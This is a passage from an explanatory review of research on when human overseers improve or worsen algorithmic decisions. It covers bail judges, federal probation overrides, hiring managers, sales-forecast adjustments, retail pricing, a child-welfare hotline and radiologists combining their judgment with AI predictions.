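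The worked example shows the first effect. A more careful overseer, who sees false cues in only 1% of ordinary cases, raises accuracy from 90% to 90.6%. If the algorithm is then given half of the facts that used to be broken-leg cues, and is right 95% of the time when it has them, its own accuracy rises to 90.9%, and the overseer's overrides lower this to 90.8%. With nine-tenths of those facts, the algorithm reaches 91.6% alone and 90.9% with the overseer. The overseer is as careful and observant as before but has fewer real cues left to find.

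In the model of Amin and colleagues, an AI with enough information does better alone than a person it assists. If the person's own evidence is worth as much as the starting belief, the AI needs about 1.5 times as much information as the person at an overlap of 45%, but only about 1.1 times as much at 67%. This result depends on people continuing to ignore the overlap. Someone who weighed both sources ideally would never do worse than the AI alone, so training people to recognise shared evidence would delay the point at which they should step aside.

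Whether the engineer's refusal to let an agent delete old emails meets the standard depends on what the agent has checked. If the company connects the agent to the lawyer's list of pending court cases, and the agent checks it before each deletion, the engineer's knowledge of a listed case is no longer private, and refusing because of that case only repeats what the agent has already considered. The engineer still has a good reason to refuse if the lawyer mentioned a case this morning and hasn't yet entered it, or if the case is listed but the agent never opens the list.

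## What happens when judges, probation officers and hiring managers may override?

Few overseers record how often they are right when they disagree with an algorithm, but researchers have reconstructed such a record, or something close to it, for bail, the supervision of people on probation or after prison, and hiring. In all three fields, an algorithm scores people, but a person makes the final decision and can depart from the score for many reasons.

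### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies 37,855 cases in which 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided whether to release a defendant before trial, between October 2016 and March 2020. The law tells the judges to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. They may not pursue any other goal, such as punishment, so fewer overrides here than in most fields should result from judges having different objectives from the algorithm's.

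The algorithm is a points scale that uses facts such as age, past arrests and pending charges. It gives each defendant risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommends detention for those with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of cases. The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and any warning from the pretrial officer. The report also includes some facts that the algorithm does not use, such as whether the defendant is homeless or has a phone number. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes.

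The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Because it recommended release far more often than detention, harsh and lenient overrides were about equally common.

Judges differ in strictness as well as in skill, and a raw comparison would confuse the two. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 84.5% of defendants, they let the algorithm release the 84.5% with the lowest scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier, and merely wants to detain more people, will then have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. Any gap comes from the choice of people:

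effect of overrides = misconduct among those the judge released − misconduct among those the algorithm would have released at the same rate

The last term is hard to estimate because some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, where they had no chance to miss a court date. Leaving them out would make the algorithm look better than it is if judges had jailed the riskier ones. Assuming the best and worst possible outcomes for them doesn't help either, because the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could then be anything from 0% to 98%.

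The court's rota gets around this. Defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random, so every judge faces a similar mix of people. Take all the defendants below some risk score, and suppose, with invented numbers, that one judge releases 80% of them and sees 12% misconduct, while another releases 90% and sees 13%. Because the two judges faced similar defendants, the higher figure comes from the extra people the second judge released. Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group, including the people in jail. The extrapolation is short because many judges release nearly all low-scoring defendants.

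Angelova and colleagues draw such a line through the real judges for each of a series of score cutoffs. They estimate that the misconduct rate would be 13.8% if the 84.5% of defendants with the lowest scores were all released, and 14.7% if every defendant were. They interpolate between these estimates to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at any judge's release rate. They then calculate the difference between each judge's misconduct rate and the algorithm's, and correct the spread of these differences for chance, since some judges heard few cases.

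In the 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues found that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at the judges' existing release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. In the published version, Angelova and colleagues report the same split between judges who did worse and better than the algorithm, and again conclude that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

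The lottery result is less strange than it sounds, because a lottery would produce a misconduct rate of 14.7% at any release rate, less than a percentage point above the algorithm's 13.8%. When a court releases more than four in five defendants, even a good ranking can lower misconduct only a little, and a few bad overrides can cancel that gain.

This comparison is also the less certain of the two. The actual misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, higher than the estimate for all defendants. Taken literally, these figures imply that the 17% of defendants whom judges jailed would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9% if released. But if the true rate for all defendants were two standard errors higher, at 16.7%, the rate for the jailed group would be about 21%, and the judges would on average have done better than the lottery. The estimate of 69% has a standard error of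 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 40%.

The comparison with the algorithm depends less on how far the lines extend. When Angelova and colleagues stopped each line at the most lenient real judge and used best and worst cases only for the few remaining people, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. To test whether the judges were pursuing some other aim, they also weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. On that measure 91% did worse, so a special concern about serious crime does not explain the result. A more sophisticated algorithm, trained by machine learning on the same inputs, would have beaten 95% of the judges.

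### What set the skilled judges apart

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to rank them reliably, so Angelova and colleagues sorted the judges into two groups. They called a judge low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group is broader than the best tenth and may include some judges who were no better than the algorithm. On average, high-skill judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while low-skill judges raised it by 3.5. Judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of .64 after correction for noise.

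Judges' years of experience, sex, race, political party, law degrees and time as prosecutors did not clearly predict their skill, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. High-skill judges and the others overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records.

Angelova and colleagues found the clearest difference between high-skill and low-skill judges when they trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts that the algorithm uses. These models resemble the model of the expert in the lens studies. The two models performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the algorithm. Low-skill judges did worse than their model, as experts usually do, but high-skill judges did better than theirs, so something outside the algorithm's inputs was helping them. The comparison is indirect, but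 it is good evidence that some overseers have private information and use it well.

Low-skill judges had much of the same information. They were less willing than other judges to release defendants with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact helped much to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or had an aggravating factor in their report, both of which did predict misconduct.

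Some judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After low-skill judges heard a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no clear change. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. Misconduct among released defendants did not detectably fall.

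In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill group said they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, and less on demographic facts such as race. With so few judges, the margins of error are wide, and people do not always know what influences their decisions.

Part of the skilled judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, whereas low-skill judges more often demanded money. Treatment or supervision may itself keep someone out of trouble. The comparison treats each decision as a choice between release and detention, so a judge who sets good conditions looks the same as one who picks low-risk people to release. If the conditions matter, an algorithm that only advised release or detention could not replace what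 these judges do, even if it had all their information.

### Probation officers

Unlike the bail court, the federal probation system in the United States records a reason for its overrides. An officer scores each person under supervision on 15 risk factors, and the total places the person in one of four supervision levels, from low to high. The officer may then choose a different level. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) followed 259,571 people on federal supervision for two years to see who had a new arrest.

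Officers overrode the score for 10.6% of people. Nearly half of these overrides fell under a policy that allowed them for people convicted of sex offences, and a few fell under similar policies on violence, severe mental illness or young people with long records. The rest were discretionary and affected 5.1% of everyone supervised. Officers had to justify each discretionary override in writing, and a supervisor had to approve every override.

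About 99% of the overrides raised the supervision level. The score put about 22,000 people in the highest level, and officers moved 33 of them down. If officers had been responding to unusual facts of every sort, some of those facts should have justified a lower level, as when a dangerous man has a stroke. It is hard to believe that only 33 of the 22,000 had such a fact in their favour.

Here is how the overridden cases turned out, sorted first by the level that the score gave and then by the level that the officer chose:

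| Supervision level | Arrest rate, by score | Arrest rate, after override | People, by score | People, after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12,766 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 9,452 | 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 5,229 | 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 33 | 17,001 |
| Total | 15.0% | 15.0% | 27,480 | 27,480 |

The scores sort these people well, apart from the 33 at the top, with arrest rates rising from 7% to 28%. After the overrides, the moderate and high levels have the same arrest rate.

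Cohen and colleagues summarise this with the AUC, the chance that a random person with a new arrest ranks above a random person without one, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Type of override | People | AUC of the score's levels | AUC after override |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
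| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The overall fall in AUC to 0.56 overstates how badly officers judged individual cases. Under the sex-offence policy, they put 93% of people into the highest level. Grouping nearly everyone together made an AUC near 0.5 almost inevitable. That is evidence against the policy, but it reveals little about what officers know. The discretionary overrides are a better test of their knowledge, and these still lowered the AUC, but by much less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

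These AUCs also rank overridden people only against each other, so they can't show whether the whole group was riskier than its scores suggested. If officers had moved every overridden person up by exactly one level, the AUC would have been the same either way. Testing this requires a comparison with people who had the same scores but were not overridden. An earlier study of 58,524 assessments in the same system, which Cohen and colleagues cite, made that comparison and found similar rates of reoffending. The people officers were more concerned about therefore do not appear to have been more likely to reoffend than others with the same scores.

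One objection is that an officer may spot a dangerous person whom the score missed, supervise that person closely, and so prevent the arrest that would have proved the officer right. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overrides only reshuffled the same cases, since the total arrest rate is 15.0% under both sets of levels. But the two rates would match even if supervision had prevented a thousand crimes, because both count the same arrests among the same 27,480 people.

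The comparison with people whom officers left alone does not show which explanation is right either. Suppose officers correctly saw that a group with a predicted arrest rate of 7% really had a risk of 14%, and supervision then halved that risk. The group's arrest rate would be 7%, the same as for everyone else with that score, and the comparison would not reveal what the officers knew. Separating the two explanations would require some variation in supervision that did not depend on the officer's opinion, much as the bail court's rota assigns judges regardless of who the defendant is.

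The officers' written reasons make the generous explanation less likely. The most common reason was a drug or alcohol problem, which the score already includes. It appeared in 25% of the discretionary overrides whose reasons Cohen and colleagues coded. More than half of all the reasons named something the score already measured, such as criminal history, unemployment or bad company. Overriding the score for one of these reasons counts the same fact twice. An officer may think the score gives a severe addiction too little weight, but formulas usually weigh factors better than people do. Other reasons were not about risk. For instance, officers moved up the cases of people who wore location monitors because those cases took more of their time.

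All of these overrides had a written reason and a supervisor's approval, as the system required. That requirement may have stopped worse overrides, which would not appear among the recorded ones, but it let through many whose reasons contained no new fact.

Studies elsewhere mostly agree. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, give a good reason for allowing overrides: a person with a high score may be physically incapacitated, much as in the broken-leg example. But in the records of 40,539 people in Ontario, they found that staff had overridden the score in 15.4% of cases and raised the level in 94.1% of those. Staff lowered the level, for any reason, for only about 370 people. The levels after override generally predicted reoffending worse than the scores did.

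An earlier Canadian study, *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012), found that overrides reduced predictive accuracy most for people convicted of sex offences, and that assessors relied partly on characteristics unrelated to risk. The federal study counted new arrests of every kind, whereas officers may worry mainly about new sex crimes. The Canadian study helps with this gap because it found that overrides also weakened the prediction of sexual reoffending.

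Minnesota gives the decision to a committee that includes a prison warden, a police officer and a treatment specialist. Duwe and Rocque found that committees overrode the score in about half of cases and that predictions got worse, according to a summary in Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*. Only 26 of the 650 people in the study were rearrested for a sex offence within four years, so a few cases could have changed the result.

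The findings vary somewhat. Among 11,008 young people in Ohio, the loss of accuracy from overrides was too small to distinguish from chance. In a Canadian sample of 3,646 people, overrides made predictions worse even though staff lowered the risk level more often than they raised it (144 to 93), so excessive caution cannot be the whole explanation. *Betting Against the Odds* (Frechette and Lussier, 2023), a study of 15,744 people in Quebec, suggests another. Overrides there were rare and seemed to arise when staff saw a mismatch between a person's predicted risk and what managing that person would require. If so, some of these overrides were not meant as predictions, and scoring them for accuracy misses their purpose. A better remedy might be to record the risk and the level of supervision separately.

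### Hiring managers

Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The companies had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green (the best), yellow or red. They showed managers the rating and encouraged them to use it, but left most of them free to choose. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Retention matters a lot to such companies because they pay for several weeks of training and half of the workers leave within 99 days.

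The test was useful even though managers could override it. As more locations adopted it, new workers stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Among the people managers hired, those rated green stayed an average of 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed an average of 17 days longer than those rated red.

In this study, a manager makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes without a job, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. A company that sees an exception cannot tell whether the manager learned something in the interview or just liked the applicant. Hoffman, Kahn and Li model what each explanation would predict across many managers. Each manager in the model sees the test result, forms a private impression that may or may not be accurate, and may be biased towards certain applicants. Managers with accurate impressions will make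 more exceptions, because they more often learn something that outweighs the test, and their hires should stay longer. Managers with strong biases or poor judgment will also make more exceptions, but their hires should leave sooner. Comparing managers' exception rates with how long their hires stay therefore shows which explanation matters more.

Among managers whose applicants had the same mix of test scores, those who made more exceptions hired people who quit or lost the job sooner. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of the workers.

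They conclude that these companies should limit managers' discretion and give the test more weight. The evidence supports a limit better than a ban, because it compares managers who make many exceptions with managers who make few. This suggests that the additional exceptions do harm, but a manager who makes two exceptions a year may have excellent reasons for both. The measure of an exception is also imperfect, since a green applicant who wasn't hired may have turned the job down. Managers were not assigned to applicants by chance, as judges were by the court's rota, so some unmeasured feature of a workplace could lead to both more exceptions and shorter stays in the job.

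### How the three fields compare

In all three fields, the average override made decisions less accurate. Judges could override for any reason that bore on risk, managers for any reason at all, and officers for any reason a supervisor would approve. None of these studies tested a rule that allowed overrides only for facts as clear as a broken leg, which is the narrow exception Meehl had in mind. They are therefore strong evidence against letting everyone override freely, but weak evidence about that exception.

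Probation officers almost always used overrides to move people to closer supervision, while judges overrode in both directions. Officers have an obvious motive for caution, because they may be blamed for a crime by someone under light supervision, while nobody notices unnecessary supervision. Some officers told Cohen and colleagues' agency that the system should err on the side of caution with sex offences. An algorithm's recommendation can weaken this motive, because the person who follows it may not bear all the blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient one made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks by making a decision. Where that happens, the override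 rate partly reflects how exposed to blame overseers feel, so a low rate doesn't prove that they agree with the algorithm.

Frequent overriding was a warning sign among hiring managers but not among bail judges, because skilled and unskilled judges overrode about equally often. Most of the judges did harm by overriding and a few did good. Comparing their override rates with their results, as was done for hiring managers, would have shown no clear relationship and could have suggested that the overrides were harmless.

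Finally, the overseers had different kinds of private information. A hiring manager's is largely an impression from an interview, which is hard to write down, whereas a bail judge's mostly comes from a written report. Angelova and colleagues therefore suggest that the algorithm should use the facts that skilled judges rely on. Defendants would then benefit from those facts whichever judge they had.

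## Where have human adjustments improved on the algorithm?

Sales forecasters have a better record with overrides than most bail judges, probation officers and hiring managers. At companies that make or sell goods, software uses past sales to predict how much of each product will sell next week or next month, and employees called demand planners adjust the figures they disagree with. Planners often have private information to justify an adjustment, because simple forecasting software has no record of next month's promotion or price rise.

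An adjustment can help without being exactly right. Let S be the software's forecast, a the adjustment and Y the sales that follow. The adjustment reduces the error when

|S + a − Y| < |S − Y|

An adjustment a improves the forecast whenever it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the correction needed, Y − S. If the software forecasts 600 units and the company sells 640, any increase of less than 80 improves the forecast and any reduction makes it worse. A planner who is unsure can also make only half the change, which is impossible when the decision is yes or no.

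### Sales forecasts at four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at the makers of medicines, food and household cleaning products, but reduced it at the fourth company, a retailer.

An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the errors before and after adjustment. It measures error as the gap between forecast and sales, divided by sales, so a forecast of 120 when the company sells 100 is off by 20%. The means leave out the most extreme 2% of values.

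| Adjustments | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward adjustments helped at both kinds of company. The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean, because a minority were very bad. The measure exaggerates this contrast somewhat, since a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount.

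*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that the manufacturers gained an average of 3.6 percentage points from adjustments. It says the gain would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept downward ones, but that figure matches the gain on the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts that the planners changed, the gain would be about nine points, which is still much better than 3.6.

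The manufacturers' planners knew something the software did not. When they raised a forecast, it had typically been about 10% too low, but they typically raised it by 20% and ended up about 9% too high. When they lowered a forecast, it had been about 14% too high, and their cuts removed almost exactly that excess. At the retailer, the forecasts that planners raised had typically not been too low.

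Larger adjustments were more reliable. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, the larger half went in the right direction 74% of the time and the smaller half 55%. For downward adjustments, it was 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think that a big change takes courage, so planners make one only with good evidence, whereas many small changes are tinkering. The food company's planners changed 91% of their forecasts. But some small changes helped. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smaller half of the adjustments in a later batch of the manufacturers' forecasts, the mean error on the downward ones rose from 29.8% to 36.0%.

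The retailer's planners scored poorly partly because their adjustments served a different purpose from the software's forecasts. They often raised a forecast of, say, 500 units to 550 to have enough stock for almost any level of demand, and a measure of forecasting accuracy counts that as error. But they had never defined what their figures meant or worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable, so nobody could tell whether the extra stock was worth its cost.

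More recent evidence is less favourable. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. It found little evidence that planners made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or weak cues.

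### Gains in part of the range

Overrides can be worth having for some products even when their average effect is near zero. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found such products at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool listed parts that stores should stop stocking, and the company's merchants could keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest, so the difference in profit between the two sets of stores measures the effect of the overrides.

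The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for parts whose sales were still rising but lowered it for mature and declining ones. For each part in each store, the gain on growing parts was roughly three times the loss on the others. The overall result was negative because growing parts made up only about a tenth of the cases, judging by the size of the three effects. The overrides probably helped with growing parts because past sales understate a growing product's future sales, and merchants can see growth coming before it shows up in the data.

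A randomised experiment at a Chinese vending-machine company supports this. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, studied 553 workers who supervised an AI system that decides how much stock to put in each machine. Workers who could override the AI without limit cut stock by 1.95%, but sales fell by 1.19%, so some of the stock they removed would have sold. In another group, whose members could make only a few reductions per machine, the benefits were largest for experienced workers, for products with high incentives and, as with car parts, for products in their growth stage.

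*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) analysed 30 million forecasts from a European grocery retailer. An AI system had forecast the sales of each product in each store on each day of 2019, and planners could override it. The researchers used decision trees, which split the cases step by step by features such as price or weather, to find out when planners changed a forecast and when that improved it. Planners paid particular attention to price, freshness and discounts. On average, their changes did not improve accuracy. Large increases were common but often inaccurate, while large reductions were rarer and generally better.

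*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from Khosrowabadi's university, KLU, adds that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and improved half of those. When they knew about something the system could not, such as a local event or a competitor's action, their chance of improving a forecast could exceed 70%. In other cases, they often corrected for weather or a discount that the system had already taken into account.

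Evidence from pricing is similar. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who follow fashion trends closely can override it with a deeper one. The managers set the same discount in every country, although customers differ between countries. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments on these overrides, which affected about 7% of daily prices.

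The first experiment covered 32,000 products whose overrides ranked poorly in a calculation of expected profit margins. Blocking these overrides raised profits, and the lowest-ranked ones did the most harm. The second experiment covered 650,000 products and blocked every override in the treatment group. Revenue fell and profit did not change significantly, but highly ranked overrides did increase profit.

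This result is surprising, because a calculation that lacks a real broken-leg fact may rank an override based on that fact very low. If many of the low-ranked overrides had been of that kind, blocking them would have cost money. At Zalando, such overrides were evidently too rare, or their benefits too small, to outweigh the ordinary mistakes.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

When overseers in these studies had an advantage, it was knowledge of the market. Call workers on a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had access to correct data while the algorithm was using wrong data. They decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk of further reports about the child or of removal from home. If the removal score is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval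 to dismiss the call.

A software fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the true values, so some scores on the workers' screens were wrong, though mostly not by much. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones less often. They excluded calls that the law required workers to pass on.

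Workers were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong. When it was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the others. When the displayed score triggered the approval rule, they sent 66% of cases for investigation overall, but 57% of those that should not have triggered it. Except at the highest scores, there was no clear sign that they spotted cases the software had rated too high.

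After the tool was introduced, the share of calls that workers sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score called for the approval rule, so they weren't simply ignoring the algorithm. But they could also hear what the caller said and look up the county's records, including correct versions of the entries that the algorithm had misread. They knew how to read those records because they had made these decisions without a score before 2016.

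Workers could have produced these results without noticing the fault, because anyone who reads the correct record and gives the score only limited weight will tend to agree more with the correct score than with a wrong one. The study is therefore better evidence for letting overseers see the original data than for any special ability to detect errors. The recalculated score is also only an algorithm's estimate, not a record of what happened to the child. Visits to the families provide a partial check. In the 11–15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody could check dismissed calls in the same way.

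College advisers also combine an algorithm's output with what people tell them. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied five advisers at Georgia State University whose software flagged students at risk of dropping out. The advisers held 5,269 meetings and chose from 20 kinds of action, such as advising a student to change courses. The researchers tested whether these actions were related to students' later grades and progress after accounting for the data an algorithm could use. They estimate that advisers plausibly used other information to aim two in three actions at the right students, and the advisers' notes mention money problems and career plans, for example. But an action that helped all students equally would also pass this test, so the estimate may be too high.

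### Conditions under which overrides help

Human overrides have the best record when they are based on facts missing from the algorithm's data. Which facts are missing depends on the algorithm and can change. The manufacturers' software only projected past sales, so a planned discount was private information held by the planners. The grocery retailer's AI system already accounted for discounts, so planners who adjusted for one counted it twice. An overseer therefore needs to know what information the algorithm uses as well as what is happening in the market.

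The overseer also needs to know roughly how large the effect is. Someone with a broken leg almost certainly won't go to the movies, but knowing about a promotion still leaves a wide range of possible sales. The manufacturers' planners knew about promotions in advance but still tended to raise forecasts too much. More than a third of their upward adjustments went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin blame this mainly on optimism, including optimism among colleagues in sales and marketing.

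Overseers have an advantage with new and growing products because the algorithm has little history to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selective overrides when past data were limited or uncertainty was high. However, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found that people helped most with long-range forecasts under low uncertainty, and least with short-range forecasts under high uncertainty. The two results may be about different kinds of uncertainty. A person can sometimes supply a fact that the data lack, but nobody can predict random swings in demand. Overrides also don't always help when sales histories are short. Zalando's products change quickly with fashion and have short sales records, yet its managers'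 overrides had no significant effect on profit overall.

Noticing a fault in an algorithm's output helps only if the overseer has something better to use instead. The hotline workers had the correct records. At the retailer in the four-company study, the software's forecasts were less accurate than repeating the previous week's sales, but the planners' upward adjustments made them even worse. People can also overreact to a single bad forecast, which may be due to chance rather than a fault in the system. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching to AI forecasts. Planners corrected forecasts in the appropriate direction and made smaller changes as the system improved, but they reacted more strongly to an AI system's errors than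 to those of a traditional model.

The retailer's planners did worse than the manufacturers' planners, even though they saw results every week rather than every month. Mixing up forecasts with stock targets explains part of this. But the manufacturers' planners did not learn much from their results either. After an adjustment in the wrong direction, their next one for that product was also in the wrong direction 33% of the time, about the same as usual. None of the companies kept usable records of why planners had made each change, and the software did not reliably measure whether changes had helped. The hotline workers did well, although it could take months to find out what had happened to a child.

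Even a well-informed overseer can make forecasts worse if the job rewards something other than accuracy. The research at the large retailer also found that overrides did harm when managers faced pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* describes grocery managers who often override accurate recommendations to order less, because their stores' performance measures penalise empty shelves much more than waste. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, which studied 19,417 combinations of products and supermarkets, found that store managers also consistently changed the orders that software advised. Such changes can be sensible if the software doesn't account for a cost that the manager bears.

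Overrides are more likely to help when the algorithm is poor. Columbia Business School describes research in which a company earned more by letting staff set prices locally than it would have from its central list prices. But the list prices were a crude system, and a better one would probably have outperformed the staff. Prices set centrally for each market, using the same information, could have raised profits by up to 27% more.

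## Why do people misuse private information they really have?

The manufacturers' demand planners often knew that sales would exceed the software's forecast, but when they raised it, they typically added about twice as much as they should have. Optimism explains some of this. Experiments have found that people also make mistakes when they combine what they know with an algorithm's prediction, even when their private information is real and they have no motive to be optimistic.

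### Averaging at a constant weight

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit that they call naïve advice weighting. A person arrives at their own prediction H, looks at the algorithm's prediction A, and settles on an average of the two:

final prediction = w × H + (1 − w) × A

The weight w should be high when the person knows something valuable that the algorithm lacks, and close to zero otherwise. But people tend to use about the same weight every time.

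Suppose that the demand for a product follows this equation, which comes from their study:

demand = 131 + 1.6 × public feature + 0.75 × private feature

The person can see both features, but the algorithm uses only the public one. If the public feature is 50, the algorithm forecasts 131 + 80, or 211 units. The table compares two products that differ only in their private feature. The person's first guess is 20 units too high for one and 20 too low for the other, and the weight is one half.

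| | Private feature of 4 | Private feature of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual demand | 214 | 286 |
| Algorithm's forecast | 211 | 211 |
| Person's first guess | 234 | 266 |
| Average of the two | 222.5 | 238.5 |
| Algorithm's error | 3 | 75 |
| Error of the first guess | 20 | 20 |
| Error of the average | 8.5 | 47.5 |

The first product's private feature adds only 3 units, so the person should have left the forecast alone. The second product's private feature adds 75 units, so averaging discards much of what the person knew. Someone who followed the algorithm on the first product and their own guess on the second would be off by 11.5 units on average, compared with 28 for the person who averages. No single weight between 0 and 1, used for both products, would get the average error below 20.

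The same habit therefore makes people follow the algorithm too closely in some cases and not closely enough in others. Telling staff to trust the algorithm more will improve forecasts for products like the one with a private feature of 4 and worsen them for products like the one with a private feature of 100.

When an algorithm lacks a fact that a person knows, the person can predict the direction of the resulting error and should correct the forecast by the size of that error. Averaging the forecast with their own estimate doesn't do this, although averaging is often a good way to use advice from another person. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, cites a meta-analysis in which people moved on average 39% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's. That is usually too little, because when two people are equally accurate, the midpoint between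 their estimates tends to be the best answer, especially if their errors are independent.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for the habit of giving an algorithm's forecasts a constant weight by asking people online to predict demand for 20 products with the forecasts in view. Private information was valuable for all of the products in one condition, none in another and only some in the third. A constant weight does limited harm when all the products are alike, because people can settle on a weight that suits them. In the mixed condition no single weight suits every product, and people's errors were 20% to 61% higher.

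In a second experiment, some people learned which inputs the algorithm used, though not how it combined them. This reduced error by 25%. Telling people about the algorithm's training data did not help significantly. A list of inputs is more useful because it shows people which of their facts the forecast already includes and which it leaves out. Such a list could have helped the grocery planners who corrected forecasts for discounts that their AI system had already accounted for.

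In a third experiment, researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only to account for their private information. This reduced error by 34%. To see why this helps, suppose the person in the example starts from the forecast of 211, adds an estimate of the private feature's effect, and underestimates that effect by a fifth. The error is then 0.6 units for the first product and 15 for the second, smaller in both cases than the error of either the algorithm or the first guess. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people for the adjustment instead of a forecast.

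These gains come from a task in which the private fact was a number with a fixed effect on demand. At work, overseers must also decide whether a fact matters at all, and a list of inputs helps less with that. Someone who learns that the algorithm omits a fact may even become more confident in a false cue.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Radiologists have a harder task than these forecasters, because much of what they know comes from the same image that the AI uses. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. With each X-ray, they received the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists read the same patients under all four conditions, with at least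 two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

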